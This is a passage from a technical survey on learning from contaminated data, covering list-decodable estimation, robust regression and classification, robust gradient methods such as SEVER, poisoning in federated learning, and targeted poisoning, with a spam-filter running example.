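| Planted values are shifted honest ones | yes for normal, Laplace and uniform data | no large gap for normal means |
| Each response is corrupt with probability η, inputs clean | yes | yes, more than polynomial |
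| Response errors are independent of the inputs | yes, even if few responses are clean | yes, 1/α against 1/α² |

### Which guarantees carry over

A learner that withstands strong contamination also withstands random and Massart noise, since both only flip labels. But its guaranteed error is still 2η or η, while zero error is achievable under those kinds of noise. Among predictors that give each point a fixed label, empirical risk minimisation reaches both limits, but randomised filters do not. If 70 per cent of the copies of x\* carry the label "spam", the optimal filter against label-only corruption calls x\* spam 70 per cent of the time. If the noise was random, this filter is wrong on x\* 30 per cent of the time however much data it sees, while a majority vote would always be right.

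Guarantees for random label noise rarely extend to an adversary. An SQ algorithm tolerates random noise at any rate below ½. But an adversary with contamination rate η can shift every answer by up to η, so an algorithm that needs answers to within 0.01 is safe only if η is below about 0.01. Klivans and colleagues found a conversion that extends guarantees against adversarial labels to strong contamination when the inputs are normally distributed or are uniform yes-or-no features.

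Hardness results for noisy labels carry over to adversarial contamination. Suppose an efficient learner for linear classifiers handled strong contamination on arbitrary inputs, with error proportional to the corrupted fraction. Under Massart noise where each label is flipped with probability at most 0.3 but very few labels are wrong overall, its error would be far below 0.3. The lower bounds for Massart noise rule this out under their assumptions.

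A guarantee against one adversary that can alter whole messages may not carry over to another such adversary if the learner has to be efficient. Blanc and colleagues' method for converting guarantees from malicious noise to strong contamination applies when honest mail may follow any distribution. For a known distribution, they proved that efficient conversion can fail if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. For any factor, say 1,000, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy on it under strong contamination at rate η/1,000.

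The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output does not change if someone adds the same message twice, once with each label. Algorithms that use only correlations between the labels and functions of the message have this property. The learner in the extreme example lacks it because it treats such a pair as proof that the adversary planted at least one of the two, which gives it information about the rest of the attack.

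## What can be learned when most of the data are corrupted?

The filters for means work only if most of the messages are honest. Suppose the clean fraction, α = 1−η, is below one half. If the company holds 10,000 messages and α = 0.2, the adversary controls 8,000 of them. It can imitate the 2,000 honest messages four times, placing each imitation around a different centre. The company then receives five clusters of the same size and shape and cannot tell from the data which one is honest. A larger sample doesn't help, because it would contain the same five clusters. To be sure of including a good estimate of the mean θ, the company needs a list of at least five estimates, or about 1/α in general.

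In list-decodable learning, the algorithm outputs a list of candidate answers instead of a single one. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied it for estimation and optimisation with mostly arbitrary data in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). The algorithm receives n points, of which an unknown subset of αn are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The adversary may choose the rest after seeing these draws. With high probability, at least one entry on the list must be close to the truth, and the length of the list may grow only polynomially in 1/α. Any such list can be shortened to order 1/α entries with almost no loss of accuracy.

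### A filter that branches

An ordinary filter finds the direction in which the data vary most and removes the messages far from the centre. With five clusters, those messages might be the honest ones. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, gave an algorithm that splits the sample when it cannot safely remove anything. It assumes only that the honest data have variance at most 1 in every direction:

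1. Give every message a weight of 1.
2. Find the direction v of greatest variance under the current weights, and the interval I along v that leaves out a fraction α/8 of the weight on each side.
3. Compute the variance of the messages inside an interval with the same centre as I and twice its width. If it exceeds a threshold of order log²(1/α), go to step 5.
4. If the variance of the whole sample along v is less than twice the threshold, add the weighted mean to the list and end this branch. Otherwise, reduce each message's weight in proportion to its squared distance from I, and return to step 2.
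5. Choose a point t and a margin R. Make one copy of the sample that keeps only messages with v·x ≥ t−R, and another that keeps only those with v·x < t+R. Continue from step 2 with each copy, but drop any copy whose weight is below αn/2.

Suppose the five clusters lie along a line at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. The variance is very large even inside I, so the algorithm splits the sample. With t = 1,500 and R = 400, one copy keeps the three clusters above t − R = 1,100 and the other keeps the two below t + R = 1,900. Further splits isolate all five. Any points between 1,100 and 1,900 would go into both copies, so a cut through the middle of the honest cluster would do little damage.

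The margin R must be large enough that each copy loses at least a fraction 48·log₂(2/α)/R² of the weight. The honest mean lies on one side of t, so one copy keeps every message within R of that mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this copy loses at most about 2/R² of the honest weight. For α = 0.2, the share of the total weight it loses is therefore at least about 80 times the share of the honest weight it loses. The reweighting in step 4 achieves the same ratio, so on at least one branch the honest messages keep three-quarters of their weight to the end, however much of the other weight is removed. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a suitable t and R always exist in step 5. Otherwise, the data would have such light tails along v that step 3 would have found a small variance.

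A second condition limits the number of branches by requiring that the squared weights of the two copies add up to no more than the squared weight of the sample they came from. Since every surviving branch has weight at least αn/2, there can be at most 4/α² of them, or 100 for α = 0.2. The company can then shorten the list.

When a branch ends, the variance in every direction is at most of order log²(1/α). If the honest mean is at distance g from the weighted mean, the honest messages alone contribute about αg² to the variance, so g is at most of order

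log(1/α)/√α.

For α = 0.2 this error bound is 3.6, ignoring constants, while the best possible order is 1/√α, or 2.2. The sample size is of order D/α, also the best possible. Charikar and colleagues had already achieved similar accuracy with the ellipsoid method, which is too slow in practice. The multi-filter computes only one top eigenvector per round. Its worst-case running time is of order n²D/α² up to logarithms, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps for D = 10,000 and n = 50,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect real data to need far fewer rounds than this bound allows.

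### What normality and higher moments add

An error of order 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest, becomes very large when α is small. If one data point in 10,000 is honest, the error is about 100 standard deviations. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, a list of order 1/α estimates can include one with an error of order √log(1/α), which is about 3 in this example.

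*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof, a counting argument, for an unlimited sample. A point μ is called possible if the sample contains, at every location, at least α times the density of a normal distribution centred at μ. The company builds its list by adding any possible point that is at least 10√ln(1/α) from all the entries so far. Each entry's region consists of the locations nearer to it than to any other entry. The entries are so far apart that at least half of the normal distribution around each one falls in its own region, so each region holds at least α/2 of the sample. The regions don't overlap, so the list has at most 2/α entries. When the company can add no more, every possible point, including θ, is within 10√ln(1/α) of an entry.

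This procedure takes far too long in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, gave an efficient alternative that checks higher moments. For any whole number k, it returns a list of order 1/α entries with error of order

α^(−1/(2k)),

in time that grows like D/α to a power proportional to k. With one honest message in 10,000, and ignoring constants that depend on k, the error is 100 for k = 1, 10 for k = 2 and about 3 for k = 4. A later algorithm reaches the order √log(1/α), but its sample size grows like D to a power of order log(1/α). For D = 10,000 and the same α, that would be about 10³⁷ messages if the hidden constant were 1. The hidden-direction lower bounds suggest that part of this cost is unavoidable.

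### Longer lists

No list of length polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error below order √log(1/α), even for normal data. Chen and colleagues asked in November 2025 what a longer list could achieve. They proved that, for any distance r up to that order, a list of length

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/r²))

is enough to include an entry within r of θ, and that no shorter list will do, up to the constant in the exponent. The length does not depend on D. If the constant were 1 and α = 0.2, the list would have about 13 entries for r = 1, 32,000 for r = 0.5 and 10¹⁸ for r = 0.25. Halving the error raises the length to its fourth power.

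A simple attack shows why the list has to grow so fast. Suppose half of the sample follows a normal distribution centred at 0, and take a point μ at distance 0.5 from 0. A normal distribution centred at μ and scaled down to 20 per cent of the sample fits underneath this half except in one tail, where the part that sticks out is only about 0.2 per cent of the sample. If the adversary supplies that part, μ becomes a possible mean. The adversary can fit about 250 such tails into the other half of the sample, in 250 perpendicular directions. The 250 possible means are about 0.71 apart, so a list with error below 0.35 needs a separate entry for each. If the points are at distance 0.25 instead, each tail takes up about 0.0002 per cent of the sample, and there is room for about 200,000 tails.

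The proof that a list of length L is enough refines the counting argument. It starts with l possible means that are all near a common centre and at least r apart, and divides space into l regions according to which mean lies furthest in the direction of each point. Under a normal distribution around the common centre, the probabilities of these regions add up to 1. If a region and the normal distribution are shifted together from the common centre to the region's mean, every point within r/2 of the shifted region is at least as close to that mean as to any other. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, widening a region of probability p by r/2 multiplies its probability by at least about exp(cr√ln(1/p)), for a constant c. If all l regions have probability 1/l, the enlarged probabilities add up to at least about exp(cr√ln l). This total cannot exceed 1/α, because the sample contains α times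 the normal distribution around each possible mean and the sets of points nearest to each mean do not overlap. So ln l is at most of order (ln(1/α)/r)². Chen and colleagues use a further inequality to handle regions of unequal probability.

Their algorithm starts from a rough list and examines the neighbourhood of each entry. It filters the sample on high-order averages, finds a subspace that nearly contains θ and whose dimension does not depend on D, and searches that subspace exhaustively. It keeps a point if it can find weights on a fifth of the messages that make their moments nearly match those of a normal distribution centred at that point. For fixed α and r, the running time is polynomial in D, but the exponent is of order log²(1/α)/r², and another term is doubly exponential in roughly the same quantity. The required sample size includes a term e^L, which for a list of 32,000 entries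 is far larger than any real dataset.

### Choosing from the list

A company can choose an entry if it has a few messages it knows are honest. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. If five clusters are far apart, a single trusted message normally shows which one is honest. If the list is long and its entries are close together, the company can compare them in pairs. For each pair, it projects its trusted messages onto the line through the two entries and keeps the entry nearer to their average. An entry close to θ can lose only to one that is about as close.

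Each comparison is one-dimensional, so the number of trusted messages needed does not depend on D. It is of order (log L)/r², where the logarithm accounts for the number of comparisons. For α = 0.2, r = 0.5 and L = 32,000, that is about 40 messages, ignoring constants. Averaging trusted messages alone would require D/r² = 40,000 of them when D = 10,000. The untrusted sample must still be as large as the list algorithm requires.

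The entire list is useful when the company's mail is again a mixture of several kinds, each making up at least a fraction α. An algorithm for list-decodable estimation assumes nothing about the messages outside the clean fraction, so any one kind can be treated as the clean data and the others as corruption. The list must therefore contain an entry near the centre of every kind. If the variance within each kind is at most 1 and the centres are separated by order 1/√α, up to logarithmic factors, the company can sort its mail accurately, even if a small fraction of the messages are planted.

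### Regression

In linear regression, a short list may not exist even without noise. Suppose the company predicts reading times from 10,000 yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, with all combinations equally common. One unknown feature adds 100 seconds to the reading time, and the others have no effect. With α = 0.2, the adversary can make every reading time in the sample look like a fair coin toss between 0 and 100 seconds. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 2,000 are honest and follow the true rule. The adversary adds 3,000 that also follow it and 5,000 that contradict it.

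The sample looks the same whichever feature is the real one. The 10,000 possible coefficient vectors are 141 apart from one another, so a list needs 10,000 entries to be guaranteed to contain one with error below 70, even though 1/α is only 5. The number of entries needed grows with the number of features.

The attack works because two of these rules predict the same reading time for half of all messages, those on the hyperplane where the two features are equal. These messages can count as evidence for both rules. For normal inputs with variance 1, two rules β and β′ give predictions within s seconds of each other on at most a fraction 0.8s/|β−β′| of messages. Rules that are far apart can therefore share few honest messages, and since each must fit a fifth of the sample, only about five such rules are possible. For this reason, algorithms for list-decodable regression assume that honest inputs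 rarely fall close to any hyperplane. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that several of these algorithms use sum-of-squares programming.

### One classifier from a mostly planted sample

For classification, the company can still ask for a single filter if the adversary only adds messages. In the heavy contamination model of Klivans and colleagues, the adversary sees m honest labelled messages and adds any others it likes, for a total of at most Qm. A clean fraction of 0.2 corresponds to Q = 5. The model excludes deletions because learning from a sample with an arbitrary part removed is a separate problem, called learning with truncation.

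Let opt be the smallest fraction of the whole received sample, planted messages included, that any rule in the class gets wrong. The filter's error on honest mail must be at most

Q·opt + ε.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 messages are honest, and the best rule makes 100 mistakes on the whole sample. Then opt = 0.01 and Q·opt = 0.05. Empirical risk minimisation meets this standard when the sample is large enough for the class. It finds a rule with at most 100 mistakes, and even if all of them fall on honest messages, its error on those messages is 100/2,000 = 0.05.

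The guarantee depends on how far the planted labels conflict with the honest ones. If the adversary repeats every honest message with the opposite label, every rule makes at least 2,000 mistakes, so Q·opt is at least 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. If a single rule fits nearly all the labels, the guarantee is strong even when four messages in five are planted. Klivans and colleagues proved that, for any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below ½·Q·opt, even if some rule in the class fits all the honest messages. For the class of all rules on a finite set of messages, the limit is Q·opt. They left open whether randomised filters could come close to ½·Q·opt for particular classes.

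Their efficient algorithm filters the sample with low-degree polynomials and then fits a polynomial to the labels, as it does when η is small. It assumes that the honest inputs follow a known hypercontractive distribution. The filter has to be more selective here because a planted majority gives it many more messages to remove, so it removes at most about one honest message for every 2Q/ε removals. With Q = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is one in 100, so even if the filter removed nearly all 10,000 messages, it would remove at most about 100 of the 2,000 honest ones, apart from a small extra allowance.

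A polynomial that approximates the true rule well on honest mail is no longer enough, because the adversary can place most of the sample where the polynomial and the rule disagree. The filter cannot check for this directly, because it tests only polynomials, and the difference between a polynomial and a rule with values +1 and −1 is not a polynomial. Sandwiching polynomials solve the problem. The rule lies between a lower polynomial p₁ and an upper polynomial p₂ at every message, including the planted ones. The gap p₂ − p₁ is a polynomial, so the filter can force its average on the surviving sample to be small. Then p₁ must be close to the rule on that sample, and the regression succeeds.

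This requires sandwiching polynomials whose average gap on honest mail is only of order ε²/Q, and such polynomials may need a high degree. For messages that satisfy k linear conditions at once, with normal or uniform yes-or-no inputs, the running time is D raised to a power of order Q²k⁶/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For a single condition with Q = 5 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 250,000.

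Some classes become much harder to learn when half of the sample is planted. A rule on yes-or-no features is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes can never turn spam into legitimate mail. Klivans and colleagues showed how to learn monotone rules under strong contamination with uniform features in time 2^(√D), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. They also proved that under heavy contamination any learner needs a number of messages exponential in D, even for Q = 2 and ε = ¼.

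In the proof, the honest mail is either all spam or all legitimate. The adversary draws an equal number of messages from the same distribution and gives them the opposite label. The company receives the same kind of sample in both cases, so it can do no better than guess. But opt is almost certainly zero. A monotone rule restricts the labels of two messages only if one has every feature of the other, and for two random messages with 100 features, the probability of this is below 10⁻¹². A sample of 10,000 messages almost certainly contains no such pair, so some monotone rule fits all the labels. The benchmark therefore requires an error of at most ¼, while the company can guarantee only ½.

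## Does robust gradient estimation protect models trained by optimisation?

Most of the learners described so far produce one kind of classifier or estimate. Companies train many other models, from logistic regressions to neural networks, by adjusting each model's D parameters step by step to lower the average of a chosen loss. The loss measures how badly the model does on one message. Each step moves against the average gradient, the vector pointing in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. As in linear regression, the company can protect each step by replacing this average with a robust estimate of the mean gradient.

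Let F(w) be the average loss over honest mail at parameters w, and let ∇F(w) be its gradient. Suppose that, at every w, the gradients of honest messages have variance at most σ² in every direction. With a sample size of order D/η, a filter for means then estimates ∇F(w) with an error Δ of order σ√η.

### From an error in the gradient to an error in the model

Suppose F is smooth, so that ∇F changes by at most M times the distance moved. If the company subtracts 1/M times its estimated gradient from w, the new parameters w′ satisfy

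F(w′) ≤ F(w) − (|∇F(w)|² − Δ²)/(2M).

The loss on honest mail therefore keeps falling while the true gradient is longer than Δ, even though the company cannot observe F.

If F is non-convex, this inequality shows only that training reaches a near-stationary point, where the true gradient has length about Δ or less, because F cannot decrease forever. That point could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

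A convex F has no poor local minima. If w is within a distance R of the best parameters w\*, the excess loss F(w) − F(w\*) is at most R|∇F(w)|, so it falls to about RΔ. If F is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the excess loss is at most |∇F(w)|²/(2μ), so it falls to about Δ²/(2μ).

| Average loss on honest mail | Guarantee after training, up to constants | Value for σ = 1, η = 0.01, R = 10, μ = 1 |
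|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | excess loss σ²η/μ | 0.01 |
| Convex | excess loss Rσ√η | 1 |
| Non-convex | gradient of length σ√η | 0.1, with no bound on the loss |

The guarantee for non-convex losses is weak because of the optimisation, not the contamination. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves that if two distributions have similar average gradients at every parameter vector, their average losses also change by similar amounts. Between any two parameter vectors in a region of width R, the two changes differ by at most R times the largest gap between the gradients. Parameters that minimise the loss on one distribution therefore nearly minimise it on the other, even if the loss is non-convex. But finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss can take exponential time.

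### Estimating every gradient

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) use a robust gradient estimate at every step. Their estimator is the dimension-halving method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, so Δ includes an extra factor of √log D. Their proof uses a fresh batch of messages at each step to keep the steps independent.

Linear regression shows how the errors behave over several steps. Suppose the measurements are standard normal, the noise in reading times has variance 1, and w is at distance r from the true coefficients β. If the loss is half the squared error, the honest gradients have variance at most 1 + 2r² in any direction. Ignoring constant factors, Δ is at most √η(1 + 1.41r), and a full step lands within Δ of β. With η = 0.01 and a starting distance of 10, the distances after successive steps are at most 1.5, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.12, and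 further steps barely reduce this bound.

This works only if the part of Δ that grows with r is smaller than μr. Otherwise, a step may not bring the estimate closer to β. For linear regression, Prasad and colleagues' analysis holds for contamination rates up to order μ²/(M² log D). If the variance of the measurements is ten times as large in one direction as in another, the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower than if the variance were equal in all directions. In their simulations, the algorithm stayed at its starting point once η was high enough.

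A company could also compute β directly from robust estimates of the average of xy and the covariance of x. But the variance of xy grows with |β|, so the error in this estimate of β does too. Gradient descent avoids this problem because, once its estimate is near β, the gradients depend only on the noise and the small remaining error.

In simulations with η = 0.1, the error of Prasad and colleagues' method stayed near 0.1 as D grew, while the errors of least squares and four robust alternatives increased. But the planted measurements were D times as large as honest ones, so a simple check of each message's length would have removed them. The method also reconstructed partly covered photographs of faces with an error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

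Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, found that momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor when the loss is strongly convex, because ordinary gradient descent already converges exponentially fast.

### Filtering after training

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, observed that a filter applied at every step seldom removes anything and costs more than the step itself. Their algorithm, SEVER, filters only after training:

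1. Train the model on the current sample until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of each message's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v along which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular direction of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each message by the square of its gradient's component along v.
5. If the variance along v is below a threshold, return the model. Otherwise, remove the messages that score above a random cutoff, as one version of the filter for means does, and return to step 1.

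At the end of training, the average gradient over the whole sample is zero, but the honest messages alone may have an average gradient of length G. The planted messages must then cancel it, which adds 99G² to the variance in that direction when η = 0.01, by the same calculation as for means. If the variance is of order σ², G is therefore at most of order σ√η.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns a point where the size of the true gradient is at most of order σ√η, plus the tolerance in step 1. The proof assumes that a single large set of messages has well-behaved gradients at every possible w. The table gives the bounds on excess loss for convex and strongly convex losses.

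Their experiments used a simpler version, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring messages in a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with training on all the data and with RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and keeps the best. They also compared it with four other scores: the distance of a point's measurements from the mean, its loss, the length of its gradient, and the gradient's distance from the average. The attacks only added points.

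One dataset recorded the activity of drug candidates, with 3,084 training points and 410 measurements each. The planted points pushed ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) towards weights of zero. With 10 per cent contamination, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. SEVER had a substantial advantage only above about 5.5 per cent contamination. Several baselines did worse than removing no points, because they mostly discarded uncorrupted points.

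The other task was to filter spam in emails from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The model was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. At 1 per cent contamination, the worst attack on SEVER caused an error of 7.3 per cent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for the baselines and 3 per cent without an attack. At 3 per cent contamination, SEVER's error rose to 13.5 per cent. In six of 48 attacks, the first model classified some planted messages correctly, so their gradients were zero and they were not removed. Removing the other planted messages made these detectable. Diakonikolas and colleagues reran the six attacks with three rounds of removal instead of two, and the error was at most 7.4 per cent.

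These results show that the directions of the gradients contain information that their lengths do not. They provide less evidence about the theorem, because for least squares the original guarantee needs a sample of order D⁵/η², which is about 10¹⁵ points for the drug data at η = 0.1, ignoring constants. A company would also have to choose the number of rounds without knowing which attack it faced.

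### The best possible rate for convex losses

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found the smallest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee for convex losses whose gradients have bounded variance. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

Rσ(√η + √(D/n)),

where R is the width of the region of allowed parameters. The second term is the error that remains even on clean data. Their polynomial-time algorithm achieves this bound, so a sample of order D/η is enough to bring the excess down to order Rσ√η.

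The first term follows from the heavy-tailed example for means, in which a strong adversary hides whether the mean of x is σ√η or −σ√η. Let the loss be −wx, where w lies between −R/2 and R/2. The best w is R/2 in the first case and −R/2 in the second, so any choice of w has an excess loss of at least ½Rσ√η in one of them.

SEVER's guarantee had the same dependence on η but required more data and stricter assumptions. Every message's loss had to be smooth, and no message's gradient could differ from the average by more than some length B. In linear regression with normally distributed measurements, no finite B exists. Even where one does, SEVER needs a sample of order

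D·B²/(ησ²) + D·B⁴/σ⁴.

Gao and colleagues added the second term after finding an error in the original proof. If the gradients vary equally in every direction, B is at least σ√D. Ignoring constants and logarithms, SEVER's sample size is then about 10¹² for D = 10,000 and η = 0.05, while D/η is 200,000.

Gao and colleagues assume only that the average loss is smooth. They place a fine grid over the parameter region, and at each step the algorithm estimates the gradient at the grid point nearest to w. Smoothness keeps this gradient close to the gradient at w. The proof then needs a well-behaved set of honest messages at each grid point, and the set may differ between points. The number of grid points is exponential in D, but the algorithm never has to list them because it finds the nearest one by rounding. They also extend the result to an unknown σ, and to average losses that are not smooth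 but have bounded slope, though in the second case the slope bound is added to σ.

The bound still depends on R, the width of the region. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) shows what can go wrong without such a limit, for learners that update w after every round and receive some false gradients. In one test, the loss was |w − 1| for 400 rounds, and 20 consecutive gradients had the wrong sign. A standard learner for unbounded problems, which takes exponentially growing steps to reach distant parameters quickly, moved far from 1.

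Their own algorithm shortens any gradient longer than a known bound B and penalises large w. Its total excess loss relative to any fixed parameters u, over T rounds with k false gradients, is at most of order |u|B(√T + k), up to logarithms. About √T false gradients, or 20 in 400, therefore leave the order of this bound unchanged. However, B limits the length of the whole gradient. If B is σ√D, contamination adds |u|ση√D to the bound per round. For D = 10,000 and η = 0.01, this is ten times the |u|σ√η expected from filtering.

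### Neural networks

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe SEVER as applicable to neural networks, but their experiments used only linear models. For a network with a billion parameters, the separate gradients of a batch of 1,000 messages contain 10¹² numbers, or about four terabytes. At η = 0.01, a sample of order D/η would be 10¹¹ messages.

Smaller batches weaken the filter. If honest gradients vary equally in every direction, 1,000 of them in a billion dimensions have a variance of about a million σ² along their top direction, even without planted messages. The company cannot set its threshold below that, so ten planted messages can shift the average gradient by about 100σ. Random sampling shifts it by more, about 1,000σ, but much of that error cancels out over many steps because its direction changes with each batch, while an adversary can push in the same direction every time. The problem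 is smaller if real gradients vary mostly in a few directions, because the sampling error then depends on the effective rank instead of the full dimension D.

SEVER needs only one direction v per round, but the company must retrain the network after each removal. SEVER also relies on planted messages having large gradients at the end of training. A large network may fit every training message, including the planted ones, which leaves all the gradients close to zero. The scores then barely distinguish planted messages from clean ones, as with the correctly classified spam, which had no gradient. SEVER's guarantee also assumes that the training sample and future mail have similar average gradients. That assumption may fail when the network has memorised its sample, so near-zero gradients on the sample are then weak evidence about future mail.

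Even an accurate estimate of the average gradient gives little protection against an attack on one rare message. If a fake invoice makes up a millionth of all mail, misclassifying it adds only a millionth of its loss to the average loss, so a model can satisfy every bound in this section and still misclassify it.

### Poisoned data and false gradients

In federated learning, users keep their data on their own devices and send gradients to a server, which combines them. A malicious user can invent data and compute its gradient correctly, or can send any vector. The second attack is at least as powerful, because the attacker could send the same gradients as in the first. This attacker can also react to the model at every step.

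Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this extra power sometimes makes no difference. In their setting, each user s has a personal model θₛ, and a penalty λ|ρ − θₛ|² pulls it towards a shared model ρ. The user's gradient for the shared model is 2λ(ρ − θₛ).

Suppose an attacker's false gradients converge to a vector g while the shared model ρ converges to the attacker's target. A user whose personal model was ρ − g/(2λ) would send the same g. The attacker can therefore compute that model, label random inputs with its predictions, and supply enough of this data that honest training approximately recovers the model. The shared model then ends up as close to the target as the attacker likes.

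The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size, false gradients that converge, and a learning method that recovers any user's preferred model from enough of that user's data. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can supply as much data as it needs. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the two kinds of attack as equivalent without mentioning these conditions, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

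The contamination models in earlier sections limit the number of planted messages, so the equivalence does not carry over to them directly. In linear regression, one planted message can produce any gradient at a given w, because the adversary chooses both its measurements and its reading time. But the message stays the same as w changes, so its later gradients may not suit the adversary. With a neural network, most vectors cannot be the gradient of any single message, even at a fixed w. In a message with 10,000 measurements and one label, the adversary can adjust 10,001 numbers, while the gradient of a network with a million parameters has a million coordinates. Poisoning may still do harm, because the adversary may not need one exact vector.

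Changing the penalty can also limit both attacks. With the squared penalty, the shared model is the average of the personal models. If the other personal models stayed fixed, one attacker among 100 users could move the shared model any distance by moving their own model 100 times as far. With the penalty λ|ρ − θₛ|, each user's gradient has length at most λ, so the server can ignore anything longer. Farhadkhani and colleagues report that a smooth version of this penalty prevented arbitrary manipulation in their experiments.

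The robust estimators that run at every step treat planted gradients as arbitrary vectors, so their bounds should also cover false gradients if η is the share of malicious users. σ then measures how much honest users' gradients differ from one another. If users disagree about what counts as spam, σ is large and the bound is weak. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence to extend an earlier impossibility result from false gradients to poisoned data. The result implies that any robust learner becomes more vulnerable to poisoning as honest users' data become more varied. Removing outliers can also discard the gradients of honest users with minority views, because those gradients may look like an attack.

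## Can a learner protect a test point that the adversary has chosen?

To measure how much mail is open to instance-targeted attacks, such as the attempt to get a fake invoice past the filter, theorists study a game, which Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe in five steps:

1. The adversary chooses the distribution of labelled mail.
2. Chance draws a training sample of n messages and, independently, one test message with its label.
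3. The adversary sees both and replaces up to ηn of the training messages.
4. The learner, which does not know the test message, receives the corrupted sample and returns a filter.
5. The learner wins if the filter labels the test message correctly.

The learner's error in this game is the probability that an adversary could get a randomly drawn message mislabelled by spending its whole budget on that message. An adversary that can pick the message will pick one that it can get mislabelled. If it writes a message unlike any honest mail, bounds on this error offer no protection.

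### Ten messages at risk instead of one

Suppose first that some rule in the class labels all honest mail correctly. Let η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, so the adversary can change ten messages. Each of ten newsletters makes up 2 per cent of mail, and a single common message makes up the other 80 per cent. The class contains a rule for every possible labelling of the ten newsletters. Each newsletter appears about 20 times in the sample.

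If the test message is one of the newsletters, the adversary reverses the labels on ten of that newsletter's 20 copies. The split labels show the company which newsletter is under attack, but not which label is true, so it guesses wrong half the time. Since 20 per cent of test messages are newsletters, the error is 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. An untargeted adversary with the same budget has to choose one newsletter to attack, which adds only 0.01 to the error if the filter guesses that newsletter's label at random.

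The number of copies varies between samples, and ten changes cannot split the labels evenly if there are more than 20. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, avoid this problem by making the vulnerable messages rarer. Each has probability η/2, so the adversary can usually relabel every copy. It gives them all the same label whatever the true label is, so the sample contains no information about the true label. For every nontrivial class of VC dimension d, this attack forces any learner, even a randomised one, to have an error of at least ηd/32 or 0.01, whichever is smaller.

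### Splitting the sample and voting

A learner can match this bound up to a constant factor if its predictions are stable, meaning that no permitted change to the sample alters them. Its error in the game is at most its ordinary error plus the probability that some permitted change would alter its prediction.

When an adversary can change a fraction η of the n training messages, Hanneke and colleagues make a learner stable by splitting the sample into about 7ηn groups, training a separate filter on each, and taking a majority vote. If the company has 100,000 messages and η = 0.0001, the adversary can change ten messages. There are 70 groups of about 1,430 messages, so the adversary can tamper with at most ten groups, or a seventh of the total. If fewer than a sixth of the filters would have mislabelled the test message without the attack, fewer than a third mislabel it after the attack, and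 the majority is still right.

The best learners for clean data have an error of at most d/(m+1) after m examples, which is 0.007 for each group's filter. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the filters mislabel the same message is at most six times that, or 0.042. In general the bound is 42ηd. Smaller groups give less accurate filters, but larger groups mean fewer votes, so the adversary needs to overturn fewer of them.

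The best possible error is therefore of order ηd, but the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,300. For η = 0.01 and d = 10, the upper bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and they list closing this gap as an open problem. A majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues gave a version that returns a single linear classifier, but its error guarantee is of order ηd³.

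Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, had already used partitioning and voting to show that any PAC-learnable class remains learnable if η shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This happens, for example, when the adversary can change √n messages, which is 1 per cent of a sample of 10,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a sample of 100 million. If η stays fixed, the error does not vanish.

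The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If 60 of the 70 filters call a message spam and ten call it legitimate, an adversary would have to change 25 groups to produce a tie, so 24 changes to the sample could not have altered the result. But a certified prediction can still be wrong, since a filter that calls every message legitimate is perfectly stable. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody considered requiring certificates to hold only when the prediction is correct. Such certificates would add nothing, because a learner that already withstands b changes could attach b to every prediction.

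### When the labels themselves are uncertain

When readers disagree about what counts as spam, no rule fits all honest mail. The simplest example has one newsletter, which a random reader labels spam with probability p. The sample consists of n such labels, and the company must predict one more. Hanneke and colleagues call this the coin game. If the company knew p, its error would be the smaller of p and 1−p, which is OPT for this problem.

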